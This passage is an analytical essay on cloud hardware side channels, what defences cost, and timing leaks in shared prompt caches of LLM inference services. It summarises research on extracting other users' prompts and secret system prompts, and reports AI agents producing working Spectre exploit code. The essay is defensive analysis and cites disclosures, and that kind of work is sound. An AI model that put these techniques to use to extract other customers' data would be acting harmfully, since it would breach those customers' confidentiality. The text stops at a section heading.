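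In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics chips. Containers are packages of software that share one operating system, and many AI services run customers' work in them. With a three-line exploit, a malicious container could take control of the whole machine, including any data and models that other customers had there.

Such bugs usually don't last. Microsoft switched off the notebook feature within two days of Wiz's report. But a processor flaw stays in the hardware until the provider replaces the chip, and software fixes can leave part of it exploitable, as they did with L1TF. An attacker who wants a method that works for years might therefore do the extra research a side channel requires.

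Still, attackers seem to make little use of the faster bugs either. Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used ChaosDB. Google Cloud says the software attacks it saw in late 2025 exploited third-party programs that customers ran, and didn't breach its core infrastructure. If attackers avoided crossing between tenants only because side channels are hard to use, we would expect them to exploit these easier bugs. So few cases are known that most attackers probably don't try to cross between tenants, because they can attack the victim directly.

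### Who would still choose a side channel

A side channel makes most sense for an intelligence service that wants one small secret from an organisation with careful staff and well-maintained software. A website's private key is also worth more to a state than to most criminals, because impersonating the site requires intercepting its visitors' traffic, which is easier for a government that can order a network operator to redirect it.

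Leaving no log on the victim's machine is an advantage, but spies often stay hidden without it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that espionage groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network devices that can't run normal security software, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many victims keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone by then.

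Mandiant describes a Chinese-linked group that used the BRICKSTORM malware and then broke into the software its victims used to manage their virtual machines. The group copied whole VMs, including some that held password vaults, and read the copies without starting them, which avoided triggering security alerts. It got everything on those machines without having to share a processor with them.

An Iranian-linked group used stolen credentials to stay inside another victim's systems for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of data. L1TF Reloaded, reading one byte per second, would collect about 63 megabytes in two years.

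Side-channel attackers leave records with the cloud provider, not the victim. The provider knows which account rented the machines, the payment method and which hosts the account used. An attacker could rent through someone else's account, but would first have to steal it by ordinary means.

Owners of the most valuable secrets can also protect them for far less than they would lose in a theft. They can rent a dedicated server, or keep their keys in a separate hardware device that never releases them into the server's memory. Side-channel attacks may therefore have few ideal victims, because such a victim must have a secret worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, guard it well against phishing and ordinary bugs, and still keep it on a shared machine with an old processor.

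A company that sells hacking tools to governments can spread the cost of its research across several clients, while a single spy agency has to cover the full cost itself. Immunity did something similar, legally, when it included a Spectre exploit in a kit for security testers. Once such a tool exists, its users pay little more than the rental.

Some states want to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of doing this, including side-channel attacks but also stolen credentials, bribery and compromised suppliers. A large model's weights are far too big for L1TF Reloaded to copy, so a thief would do better to use the attack to steal a key or login for the system that stores them.

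RAND also recommended confidential computing, the technology behind confidential VMs, to protect a model's weights while the model runs. SKYFALL and Mior have since weakened that protection, but only against an attacker who controls the host. An outsider doesn't have that control, so would still turn to the easier methods on RAND's list.

### Whether AI lowers the cost

Labour is by far the largest cost in the 1,000-host example, so AI that can do the research would lower the total much more than cheaper machines would. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working test code for known side-channel attacks. A single AI agent with measuring tools failed in all ten attempts to produce working Spectre code on an Arm server chip. It put instructions in the wrong places and, when nothing leaked, often attributed the result to noise or existing defences.

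The researchers then gave the system reference notes about mistakes the model tended to make, and added a second agent to check the first one's work. The success rate rose to 70%. With a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, the system reached 100% on Spectre in some tests, and with Qwen3-Coder it reached 80% on Prime+Probe. One working program cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably need less help.

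These programs demonstrate known attacks, which would put them on rung 1. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret bytes. An attacker would also have to get past a provider's defences, find the victim and follow a long chain of addresses without error.

AI has become much better at this kind of work on ordinary software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measured how well a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used the model, noted that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. L1TF Reloaded also combined two flaws that seemed harmless on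 their own, but those flaws were partly in hardware and the benchmarks cover only software.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

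Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal AI model helped to find in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, closer to the hardware, but this was a software flaw, not one in a processor.

Work on processors is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically studied using language models to discover side channels. By November, *ProcReverser* (2026) was using several AI agents to work out a processor's hidden behaviour from the outside, as a step towards finding vulnerabilities. Automated searches can find such flaws, as one did with AMD's TSA flaws.

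AI makes the other methods easier too. With AI help, researchers turned a two-year-old bug in PHP, a language that many websites run on, into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The flaws could affect 70% of websites. A criminal with the same tools would probably look for similar bugs before attacking a processor.

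Criminals' use of AI so far fits this expectation. In data ending in November 2025, Verizon found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware activity involved techniques with at most one known example. The median case used a technique that already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Kutscher wrote that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human mistakes and badly run systems. Criminals' use of AI is changing quickly, though. Mandiant (2026) reported in September that attackers had moved from asking chatbots for help to letting AI agents run whole stages of an attack. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes criminals as well as states automating their attacks this way.

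Defenders also use AI to find and fix bugs. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes one large batch of repairs. If AI removes ordinary bugs faster than attackers can exploit them, side channels become more attractive by comparison.

The earlier example shows how these effects can offset each other. With a 25% chance of success for the side channel and 5% for phishing, the secret had to be worth more than $1.75 million to justify the side channel. If AI cut the cost of both methods by 90%, the difference in cost would fall from $350,000 to $35,000 and the threshold to $175,000. Many more secrets are worth that much. But if AI also raised phishing's chance of success to 20%, the threshold would rise to $700,000, and at 25% the attacker would have no reason to use the side channel.

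## Whether defenders spent too much or too little

Every defence against side channels costs money, because machines do less work or engineers spend time on it. A company spends too much when it adopts a fix that costs more than the loss it would prevent, and too little when it passes up a fix that would cost less than the loss it would prevent, so it can do both at once with different fixes.

### When a fix is worth its cost

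Let *c* be what a fix costs per year, *L* the loss from a successful theft, and Δ*p* the amount by which the fix lowers the yearly chance of one. The fix is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion a year on servers, and would lose $500 million, together with its customers, if one tenant stole another's data. A fix that slowed every server by 1% would cost about $10 million a year, because the provider would have to buy that much more capacity. The fix would be worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 2 percentage points.

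Δ*p* depends on which fixes are already in place. A second fix for the same weakness may add almost nothing, even if it would have been valuable on its own.

The provider also pays the whole cost of the fix but suffers only part of the loss, since the stolen secrets belong to its customers. If its own share of the $500 million were $100 million, the 1% fix would have to lower the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points to be worth its cost to the provider. A provider that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little.

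### Which workloads pay

Many fixes slow down the operating system's kernel or add work whenever a program calls it. A program that constantly reads files or handles network traffic can therefore lose a lot of speed, while one that mostly does calculations loses very little because it seldom calls the kernel.

*Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) describes a version of the Linux kernel rewritten to block Spectre attacks comprehensively. On SPEC, a set of tests that mostly involve calculation, the overhead was usually below 1% and never above 5%. On UnixBench, which uses the kernel heavily, and on some tests of reading and writing data, the overhead was three- to tenfold. Few operators would accept that, which is one reason the fixes in ordinary use are narrower.

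The slowdowns from ordinary fixes can still add up. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* reports that Intel's Meteor Lake laptop chips ran at 93% of their original speed on up-to-date Linux two years after launch. In further tests, a fix for one Spectre variant, branch history injection, measurably slowed a number of workloads. The fix may not explain the whole 7% drop, since other software had changed too.

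According to Phoronix's *Intel CPU security mitigation costs from Haswell through Panther Lake*, Intel's Panther Lake chips still need software fixes for four Spectre-type weaknesses, but not for Meltdown or L1TF, and the fixes slow them much less than they slow older generations. Defence therefore slows old processors the most, and these are also the processors that L1TF Reloaded requires.

### The case that defenders spent too much

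In October 2024 Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, complained about "completely theoretical attacks that have never actually shown themselves to be used in practice". He was responding to a proposed kernel change that he thought probably wouldn't work on two new families of Intel processors, according to Harper's *Linus Torvalds is "fed up with buggy hardware and completely theoretical attacks"*. He wanted Linux developers to do nothing until the chip makers said whether action was needed.

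Torvalds made two objections. The first, that nobody uses these attacks, still fits the public record for clouds, although L1TF Reloaded has since shown that one of them works. The second was that chip makers should deal with their own mistakes. If they had to pay for the software fixes, they would have more reason to design chips that don't need them. But a cloud provider that waited for chip makers to act would leave its tenants exposed. The danger in this case was also at least partly real, since an Intel engineer replied that the new processor feature under discussion did create speculation problems, which Intel meant to solve with another feature.

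In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop the Spectre protections in Compute Runtime, Intel's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, reports a 20% performance gain.

The two companies reasoned that the extra protection was no longer worth the slowdown, because the kernel already defended against Spectre and Compute Runtime would warn anyone whose kernel lacked those patches. Ubuntu kept its kernel protections, and readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that only programs using certain graphics-computing interfaces would run faster.

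Schneier, a security expert, agreed with the decision for a different reason. He wrote that these attacks are hard to get working, seldom yield useful data, and compete with much easier methods. One reader, Clive Robinson, objected that this assumes researchers have already found all the attacks of this type. His objection to Schneier's reason is fair, but it applies less to Intel and Canonical's, because they claimed only that one protection duplicated another. That can be true however many people want to attack. They could still be wrong if the dropped protection had been hiding some other bug.

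### Seven years of partial fixes

L1TF is the best example of the opposite mistake. AWS's 2018 slides, *Mitigating Spectre and Meltdown*, list four defences against it: emptying the L1 cache before a VM runs, turning off hyperthreading, controlling which programs share a core, and "secret hiding", which means keeping secrets out of the hypervisor's reach. Secret hiding later protected Amazon's customers from L1TF Reloaded.

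Hertogh and colleagues work out what a malicious VM could still read besides its own data under different combinations of the first three defences.

| Defences | What the VM could still read |
|---|---|
| None | The host's data and other tenants' data |
| Empty the L1 cache and keep other tenants off the core | The host's data |
| The same, and pause the other hyperthread whenever the hypervisor runs | Nothing |

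Google and Amazon chose a version of the second row, which left the gap that L1TF Reloaded later exploited.

The choice was defensible in 2018 because it stopped the known attacks between tenants at a bearable cost, and nobody had shown a practical way around it. It became harder to defend after 2019, when researchers described the combination of flaws that L1TF Reloaded would use. Google responded by searching for half-Spectre code and removing it. Hertogh and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this, because programmers write such code constantly and automated scanners can't guarantee to find every instance.

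Several spot mitigations can also slow machines more than a single blanket mitigation would. If a provider installs ten spot mitigations and each slows its machines by 0.5%, the total slowdown is about 5%. A blanket mitigation that slowed the machines by 3% and made all ten unnecessary would be better, and it might also block attacks that nobody has discovered. But the provider would have to remove the old fixes to get the benefit. If it kept them, the total slowdown would be nearly 8%.

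### Removing guest memory from the hypervisor's reach

Linux normally keeps a "direct map", which gives the kernel an address for every piece of physical memory in the machine. This is convenient for programmers, but it is also what lets an attacker make the hypervisor fetch a neighbour's data. Corbet (2026), in *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map*, describes a proposal to change this for VMs:

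1. When the host sets aside memory for a VM, the kernel deletes that memory from the direct map.
2. If an attacker then tricks the kernel into speculatively reading another VM's memory, the kernel has no address that leads there, so the data never enters the cache.
3. The hypervisor sometimes has a legitimate reason to read a VM's memory, for instance when it imitates a disk. It does so through the address space of the one host program that runs that VM.
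4. When the VM shuts down, the kernel puts the memory back into the direct map.

Amazon's Nitro system uses the same general idea. Hertogh and colleagues found that it also kept the contents of customers' processor registers out of the usual hypervisor record.

Unmapping memory slows the system mainly by affecting address translation. Linux generally maps memory in huge blocks because the processor can store only a limited number of recent translations. Unmapping part of a block splits it into smaller pieces, so the processor has to look up addresses more often. Every core must also discard its old translations when the map changes. Corbet notes that earlier tests found splitting blocks had a smaller effect than some developers had feared, and Hertogh and colleagues describe the overall slowdown from unmapping as low.

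This defence leaves the hypervisor's own data exposed, and Hertogh and colleagues note that some shared buffers for disks and networks are hard to unmap. It also would not help against the Cloud Run attack, which relied on the victim's own use of the cache.

### Address space isolation

Google's defence, address space isolation (ASI), hides sensitive memory most of the time instead of permanently. Google engineer Brendan Jackman explains how it works in *Address Space Isolation (ASI) 2024*:

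1. The kernel normally runs with a restricted map that leaves out sensitive data.
2. If it needs such data, the attempt to read it fails, and the kernel switches to the full map. At that point it can erase anything an attacker has taught the branch predictor.
3. Before it hands control back to a VM, the kernel returns to the restricted map and can clear any secrets left in the processor's buffers.

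This approach saves time because the kernel seldom needs the full map. If clearing the processor takes 10 microseconds and only 2% of visits to the kernel touch sensitive data, clearing it only on those visits reduces the average delay from 10 microseconds per visit to 0.2.

Jackman reported in July 2024 that Google's internal version of ASI slowed every end-to-end measure of performance by less than 5%, and often by less than 1%. The public version is less polished. The table gives his August 2025 results from *First steps for ASI (ASI is fast again)*.

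| Test | Effect of turning ASI on |
|---|---|
| Reading files directly on the machine | 13.1% fewer reads per second |
| Compiling the Linux kernel directly on the machine | Took 7.6% longer |
| Compiling the Linux kernel inside a VM | Took 5.8% longer |

These tests included a slow clearing step that no known flaw on that processor required. Without it, the 7.6% fell to 5.0%. The loss in file reading had dropped from 70% in an earlier version to 13%, but Jackman still didn't consider that acceptable. File reading matters less to Google, whose deployment protected only hosts running VMs.

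The best argument for ASI is that it would have blocked VMScape, the attack from a rented VM on the host's software, before anyone published it. *Let's merge ASI* (Jackman, 2025) describes a general rule that the kernel applies at each switch between programs, based on who controlled the processor last and who could be harmed next. Because a VM may have trained the branch predictor, the kernel clears the predictor before running the host program that manages the VM, which removes the training that VMScape relied on.

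ASI is not complete protection either. The version Jackman proposed in 2024 hid the memory of VMs and ordinary programs but treated everything else as harmless. Hiding everything by default would be safer, but a small change elsewhere in the kernel could then cause a sudden slowdown. Jackman's version also didn't pause the other hyperthread, so a tenant on an L1TF-vulnerable core might still read secrets while the kernel was using the full map. In his *Address Space Isolation* slides (2024), Jackman wrote that the approach "probably prevents all existing attacks" but was "obviously not watertight".

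A third option, the research design Quarantine discussed by Hertogh and colleagues, would go further by running the hypervisor on separate cores from the tenants. It would stop every attack that depends on the attacker and the hypervisor sharing a core, but its designers didn't report how well it performs with more than one VM.

Standard Linux has been slow to adopt any of this. Developers at a 2022 meeting objected that deciding which memory is sensitive would create work throughout the kernel (LWN 2022). By March 2026, the proposal to unmap VMs' memory had been circulating for 20 months without being accepted. Jackman considers something like it the "endgame for cloud providers" and has been breaking ASI into smaller pieces, some of which would also help that proposal. In the meantime, Amazon and Google can afford to maintain their own versions of Linux, but small hosting companies usually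 can't, so they have to rely on the spot mitigations.

The timing of Google's response suggests that it spent too little on protecting its older machines. It had a working version of ASI ten months before the researchers reported L1TF Reloaded, but according to Hertogh and colleagues, it deployed ASI on its L1TF-vulnerable processors in response to their attack. Limiting ASI to those processors also reduces its cost. If they made up a tenth of the fleet in the $1 billion example, a 1% slowdown would cost about $1 million a year. ASI would then be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a theft by more than 0.2 percentage points, instead of 2, but nobody knows whether the real chance was even 0.2%.

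### Why the lack of thefts doesn't settle it

The number of successful thefts is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so a public record with no known thefts doesn't show whether the fixes were worth the money. The record would be the same if nobody had tried, and the fixes had blocked nothing so far, or if a hundred groups had tried and the fixes had stopped them all, which would easily justify the spending. The fixes may also have discouraged people from trying, which would itself be a benefit.

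The defences against L1TF had a gap for seven years, so they can't have blocked anyone who knew how to exploit it. The absence of known thefts through that gap must therefore have another explanation, such as attackers lacking interest or skill, or thefts going unnoticed. This is only a partial test of the defences, because they still forced attackers to find a combination of two flaws instead of using one, which may have deterred them.

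In his comments on Schneier's post, Robinson wrote, "If we don't look we can not know." Better data would require somebody to count attempts. A provider could put decoy logins, stored nowhere else, in the memory of VMs on hosts that it deliberately left unpatched, away from real customers. If anyone used one of those logins, somebody had probably read it from memory.

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley described a more general difficulty. A successful attack can prove that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack might come tomorrow. So nobody can refute the claim that a system needs a certain fix to be secure, since that would require showing that a system was secure without it. New attacks can therefore justify more defences, but no period without attacks is long enough to justify removing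 one. Herley concluded that mistaken defences accumulate and that nobody has a systematic way to rank them.

One reply is that people can make narrower claims that tests can refute, such as "Without this fix, a tenant can read another tenant's memory on this machine." L1TF Reloaded tested a very similar claim. Jackman's team keeps a set of working attacks and checks that ASI stops them. But such tests show only that a fix works, not that anyone would have attacked without it.

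Another reply is to compare costs and benefits without claiming that any fix is necessary. An estimate that a fix lowers the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points could in principle turn out to be wrong, and a defender can drop the fix if the estimate falls. Intel and Canonical's decision also shows that defences don't always accumulate. They removed one without having to prove the system was secure, because another did the same job.

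Herley's argument does not prove Torvalds right. The claim that nobody uses these attacks is falsifiable, because one confirmed theft would refute it. But when detection is poor, the claim could go unrefuted for years even if it were false.

### Choosing fixes by who the tenants are

An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by working out which attackers could reach a machine. Linux's attack-vector controls let administrators turn groups of fixes on or off based on where an attack would come from. The kernel documentation defines five groups.

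| Attack vector | What the attacker does | When an operator might turn the fixes off |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | Uses a program to read the kernel's memory | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| User-to-user | Uses a program to attack another program | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Guest-to-host | Uses a VM to read the hypervisor's memory | No untrusted VMs run on the machine |
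| Guest-to-guest | Uses a VM to attack another VM | No untrusted VMs run on the machine, or it has only one VM |
| Cross-thread | Attacks code on the other hyperthread of the same core | Untrusted work never shares a core with anything else |

A company that rents a whole server to run its own simulations could turn off most of these fixes and recover some speed. A provider that sells VMs to strangers has to keep both sets of guest fixes. It might drop the user fixes on hosts where only its own programs run, but an intruder who took over one of those programs could then read more data.

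The controls also cover flaws found later, because developers assign each new fix to the relevant groups. The fix for VMScape, for example, belongs only to the guest-to-host group. An operator who has already chosen the right groups usually doesn't need to change anything when a fix is added.

The default settings don't give full protection because they leave hyperthreading on. Turning it off would reduce the number of tasks a machine can run at once. An operator with L1TF-vulnerable processors and untrusted tenants has to choose the stricter setting, which turns hyperthreading off, or find another way to keep tenants apart.

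Each set of controls also applies only to the system it runs on. A provider can protect its host from every VM, but a customer who runs strangers' programs inside a VM still has to keep the user fixes turned on in that VM.

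## How timing leaks in AI inference services differ

An AI inference service runs a trained language model that answers prompts from many customers. The service's own software can leak one customer's text to another even on processors with no known flaws, so turning on every processor fix in Linux would not stop the leak.

### How a prefix cache works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it can answer, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt. These depend only on the token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same first 3,000 tokens need the same numbers for that opening. A prefix cache stores the numbers for reuse. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how serving software typically finds a match:

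1. The server divides the prompt into blocks of tokens, starting from the beginning.
2. It computes a short code for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's code, so each code depends on all the text up to that point.
3. It looks up the codes in order until it reaches one that isn't in the cache.
4. It loads the stored keys and values for the blocks it found and computes the rest.

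The codes do not identify who sent the text. Suppose one customer sends a merger agreement followed by a request for a summary, and another then sends the same agreement followed by a request for a translation. If the customers share a cache, the server reuses the processing it did on the agreement for the first customer.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate how much time this saves. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 chip, computing the keys and values takes about 0.045 milliseconds per token, while loading them from the cache takes about 0.00035. For a 3,000-token agreement, the saving is

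3,000 × (0.045 − 0.00035) ≈ 134 milliseconds

The estimate assumes the chip works at full efficiency, so the real saving may be larger. The saving also grows with model size.

The saving shortens the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. An attacker can measure this delay by requesting a one-token answer. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains that if the attacker has never sent the text before, a fast reply suggests that another customer recently did.

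Providers share caches between customers because different people's prompts often begin with the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured a reuse rate of 25% between users in one collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 7% within a single user's prompts. Coding assistants probably increase the overlap because they add the same long instructions before every user's request.

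### What the attacker needs

*CachePrune* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the same access as any other user and knows how the service splits text into tokens, which is public information. The table compares this attacker with one using L1TF Reloaded, which was used to steal a key from another VM on Google Cloud.

| | L1TF Reloaded | Prefix-cache attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A rented VM on the victim's host | An account with the same service |
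| Processor | An older Intel model | Any |
| Time difference to detect | Nanoseconds | Under 1 millisecond for one token, often hundreds for a long prompt |
| Time available | As long as both VMs stay on the host | Often a few minutes after the victim's request |
| Text needed beforehand | None | The opening of the victim's prompt, known or guessed |
| What the attacker learns | Anything in the victim's memory, at about one byte per second | Whether somebody recently sent that opening |

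A long prompt produces a time difference large enough for this attacker to measure over the internet, without the extra work that the Cloudflare attack needed.

The attacker also doesn't have to search for the victim's physical host, because the service assigns requests to servers. This usually helps a great deal, but if a service has several servers with separate caches, the attacker's request could go to one that never handled the victim's prompt.

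Many services cache a prompt only if it is long enough. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, observed minimum lengths of 256 and 1,024 tokens. An attacker can reach these minimums by copying the public instructions that coding assistants place before a user's private request. The researchers examined 17 sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each had at least 1,559 tokens that an attacker could reproduce exactly.

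### Which services shared their caches in 2024

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with a stranger's prompt was practically impossible. To test whether accounts shared a cache, they sent a prompt from one account, then another with the same first 95% from a second account. The researchers timed 250 replies to matching prompts and 250 to fresh ones. They attributed a difference to caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

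Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI shared a cache between organisations for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, but not for its chat model, GPT-4o mini.

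At most of these providers, the researchers detected caching after the first account sent its prompt only once. For the affected OpenAI model and the same model on Azure, the first account had to send the prompt 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services spread requests across servers with separate caches. On these services, an attacker would often miss a victim who sent a prompt once.

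Detection from a single timing scored around 0.8 for most services, on a scale where guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Detection was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens, but dropped to the level of guessing as prompts became very short.

The count of eight is probably too low, because DeepSeek's own responses showed that it was caching the test prompts even though the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. The responses also indicated that DeepSeek kept different users' caches separate.

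Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. Customers can learn about the leak from updated documentation, but the update doesn't close it, so fewer than five providers may have fixed the problem. OpenAI had fixed its model by the time the study appeared.

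### How a gateway undid the separation

Some customers use models through a gateway, a company that offers many providers' models through one account. OpenRouter, a large gateway, normally signs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single organisation and may let them share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested for timing leaks between 12 November and 8 December 2025, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He reached each model in three ways: directly, through OpenRouter's shared credentials, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. For each route he tested one account against itself and then two accounts against each other, which made six tests per provider. Each test used 250 pairs of 4,096-token prompts, with one fresh prompt and one matching prompt in each pair. The matching prompt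 shared its first 3,891 tokens with a prompt the "victim" had just sent.

The table shows whether one account could detect another's prompts.

| Provider | Reached directly | Through OpenRouter's shared credentials | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | Yes, in 100% of reported token counts | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Yes, by timing | Not detected |
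| OpenAI | Not detected | Yes, in 4.8% of requests | Not detected |

Only the Fireworks result relied on timing. Answers to matching prompts began after 0.386 seconds on average, compared with 0.428 seconds for new ones. For Groq and OpenAI, Fahey used the cached-token count, which some services return with each answer to show how much of the prompt came from the cache. Providers usually charge less for those tokens.

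The count makes an attack much easier because network delays don't affect it. When Fahey tested Groq directly from one account, cached prompts took longer on average than fresh ones (0.766 seconds versus 0.460). An attacker relying on speed would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but the count correctly showed that the cache was working. Adding random delays to hide the timing would not stop this leak.

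OpenAI's 4.8% is well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting caching by token count. He still treated it as a leak, which is reasonable because two accounts wouldn't send the same thousands of random letters by chance. But an attacker who made only one attempt against a particular OpenAI customer would usually learn nothing.

Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of his paper a month later. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing more after giving it access.

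Sun and colleagues tested 24 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter in late July and early August 2026. One account could still detect another's prompts on 12 of them. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, and results for the other 11 were unclear. They used only one pair of accounts, so other customers' results could differ.

They also tested five open-source programs that companies use to build their own gateways. None gave each customer separate provider credentials by default. A large gateway may be unable to do so. Anthropic, for example, keeps caches separate between workspaces when customers reach it directly, but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces.

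### Confirming a known text

The easiest attack on a shared cache is to check whether someone has sent a particular document. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents using DeepSeek's commercial service. All its users went through a single DeepSeek account, so they shared a cache. The attacker had a list of 200 long documents, and the victim submitted 100 of them. The attacker sent each document once and treated any answer that began within two seconds as a match. This identified the victim's documents with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate.

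A law firm's rival might use this to learn that somebody was working on a certain merger agreement, and a competitor might use it to confirm that a leaked set of instructions was genuine. But the attacker learns only that the text came from one of the customers sharing the cache. That identifies the victim only if the group is small or few people have the document.

False positives would also be a bigger problem in a real attack than in the experiment, where half the documents on the list were in the cache. If an attacker checked 1,000 documents and the victim had sent only one, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms. The attacker couldn't simply check those 50 again, because the first check puts each document in the cache. By the time that copy expires, the victim's is likely to have expired too.

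Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. A match takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so a match is easy to detect. In a local test, Song and colleagues examined whether an attacker could tell if a victim had asked about a named person and a particular illness. Using five differently worded questions, the attacker detected 95.4% of the cases where the victim had. But the attacker also wrongly reported a match in 15.2% of cases where the victim had asked about the same person and a different illness.

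### Reconstructing an unknown prompt

An attacker can try to guess unknown text one token at a time, which makes the search much smaller. If a secret has eight words and each is one of four possibilities, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets, but an attacker who can check each word separately needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses.

Gu and colleagues tried this on real services and failed. They couldn't reliably detect the tiny amount of time saved by one extra cached token, and each guess was itself cached, which distorted later measurements. A single wrong token also ruins the rest of the search, because the cache matches prompts only from the beginning.

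Song and colleagues got around these problems on their own server, where they ran a chatbot with 200 secret system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every user's message. The attacker could repeat measurements, because sending the chatbot a message put its system prompt in the cache at any time, and sending 15 unrelated requests cleared the cache in about five seconds. The attacker used a small language model, trained on similar prompts, to guess the next token.

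Each recovered token took an average of 5.57 guesses. For each guess, the attacker took ten timings and compared them with ten for a deliberately wrong token, so the total was

5.57 × 20 ≈ 111 queries per token

The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy. If each token had an independent 89% chance, the attacker would get 20 in a row only about 10% of the time. Even in the 100 prompts where the attack did best, it recovered an average of only 11.6 tokens, and its longest recovery was 81. Song and colleagues blame the short recoveries on the model that suggested the guesses, not on the timing, since the attack gave up after 80 failed guesses at the same position.

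*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of the answers instead of their speed. SGLang, a widely used serving program, answered waiting requests in order of how much of their text was already in the cache, starting with the most. The attacker sends a group of identical filler requests, then the guesses, then more of the same filler. Once the server has processed the first few filler requests, the rest match the cache completely. A correct guess matches just as much text, so it keeps its place between the two groups of filler. Wrong guesses match one token less, so their answers come last.

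The researchers tested this on one graphics chip in their own laboratory. The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt.

| Type of prompt | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Not recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank templates | 56 | 102 | 22 | 4,843 |
| Role-playing instructions | 120 | 33 | 0 | 1,502 |
| Short tasks | 899 | 101 | 0 | 2,183 |

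Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count partial recoveries as successes. They recovered only 31% of the fill-in-the-blank prompts in full.

The guesses also make up only a small part of the traffic. The test server could process 16 requests at once, and the attacker must send more than 16 filler requests both before and after the guesses in each round. With one guess per round, as in these tests, each guess needs at least 34 filler requests. An average short task takes 2,183 guesses, so it would also need over 74,000 filler requests. A real attacker could send less filler by testing many guesses in each round.

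The average success rate rose to 99% when the attacker already knew the prompt's template and wanted only the details a user had filled in. In one example, the attacker needed only 60 guesses to recover a person's sex, age, weight and height from a request for a diet and exercise plan. This may be the most realistic danger, because people who use the same AI application often share a template. But the researchers did not determine whether the attack would reach the right server in a public cloud.

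Sun and colleagues reconstructed a small secret on a production gateway from the cached-token count. They planted eight words, each with four known possibilities, in a victim account they controlled. A correct guess raised the count by one. To cancel out the effect of their own guesses, they sent the same guesses after an opening the victim had never used and compared the two counts. They recovered all eight words with 258 requests, half of which were a check that repeated the experiment without the victim.

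The same method would need 98,370 requests if each position had 2,048 possible words instead of four. Two other live attempts, with eight possibilities per position, ended without an answer because the opening was missing from the cache for one of the guesses. Sun and colleagues found no production service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

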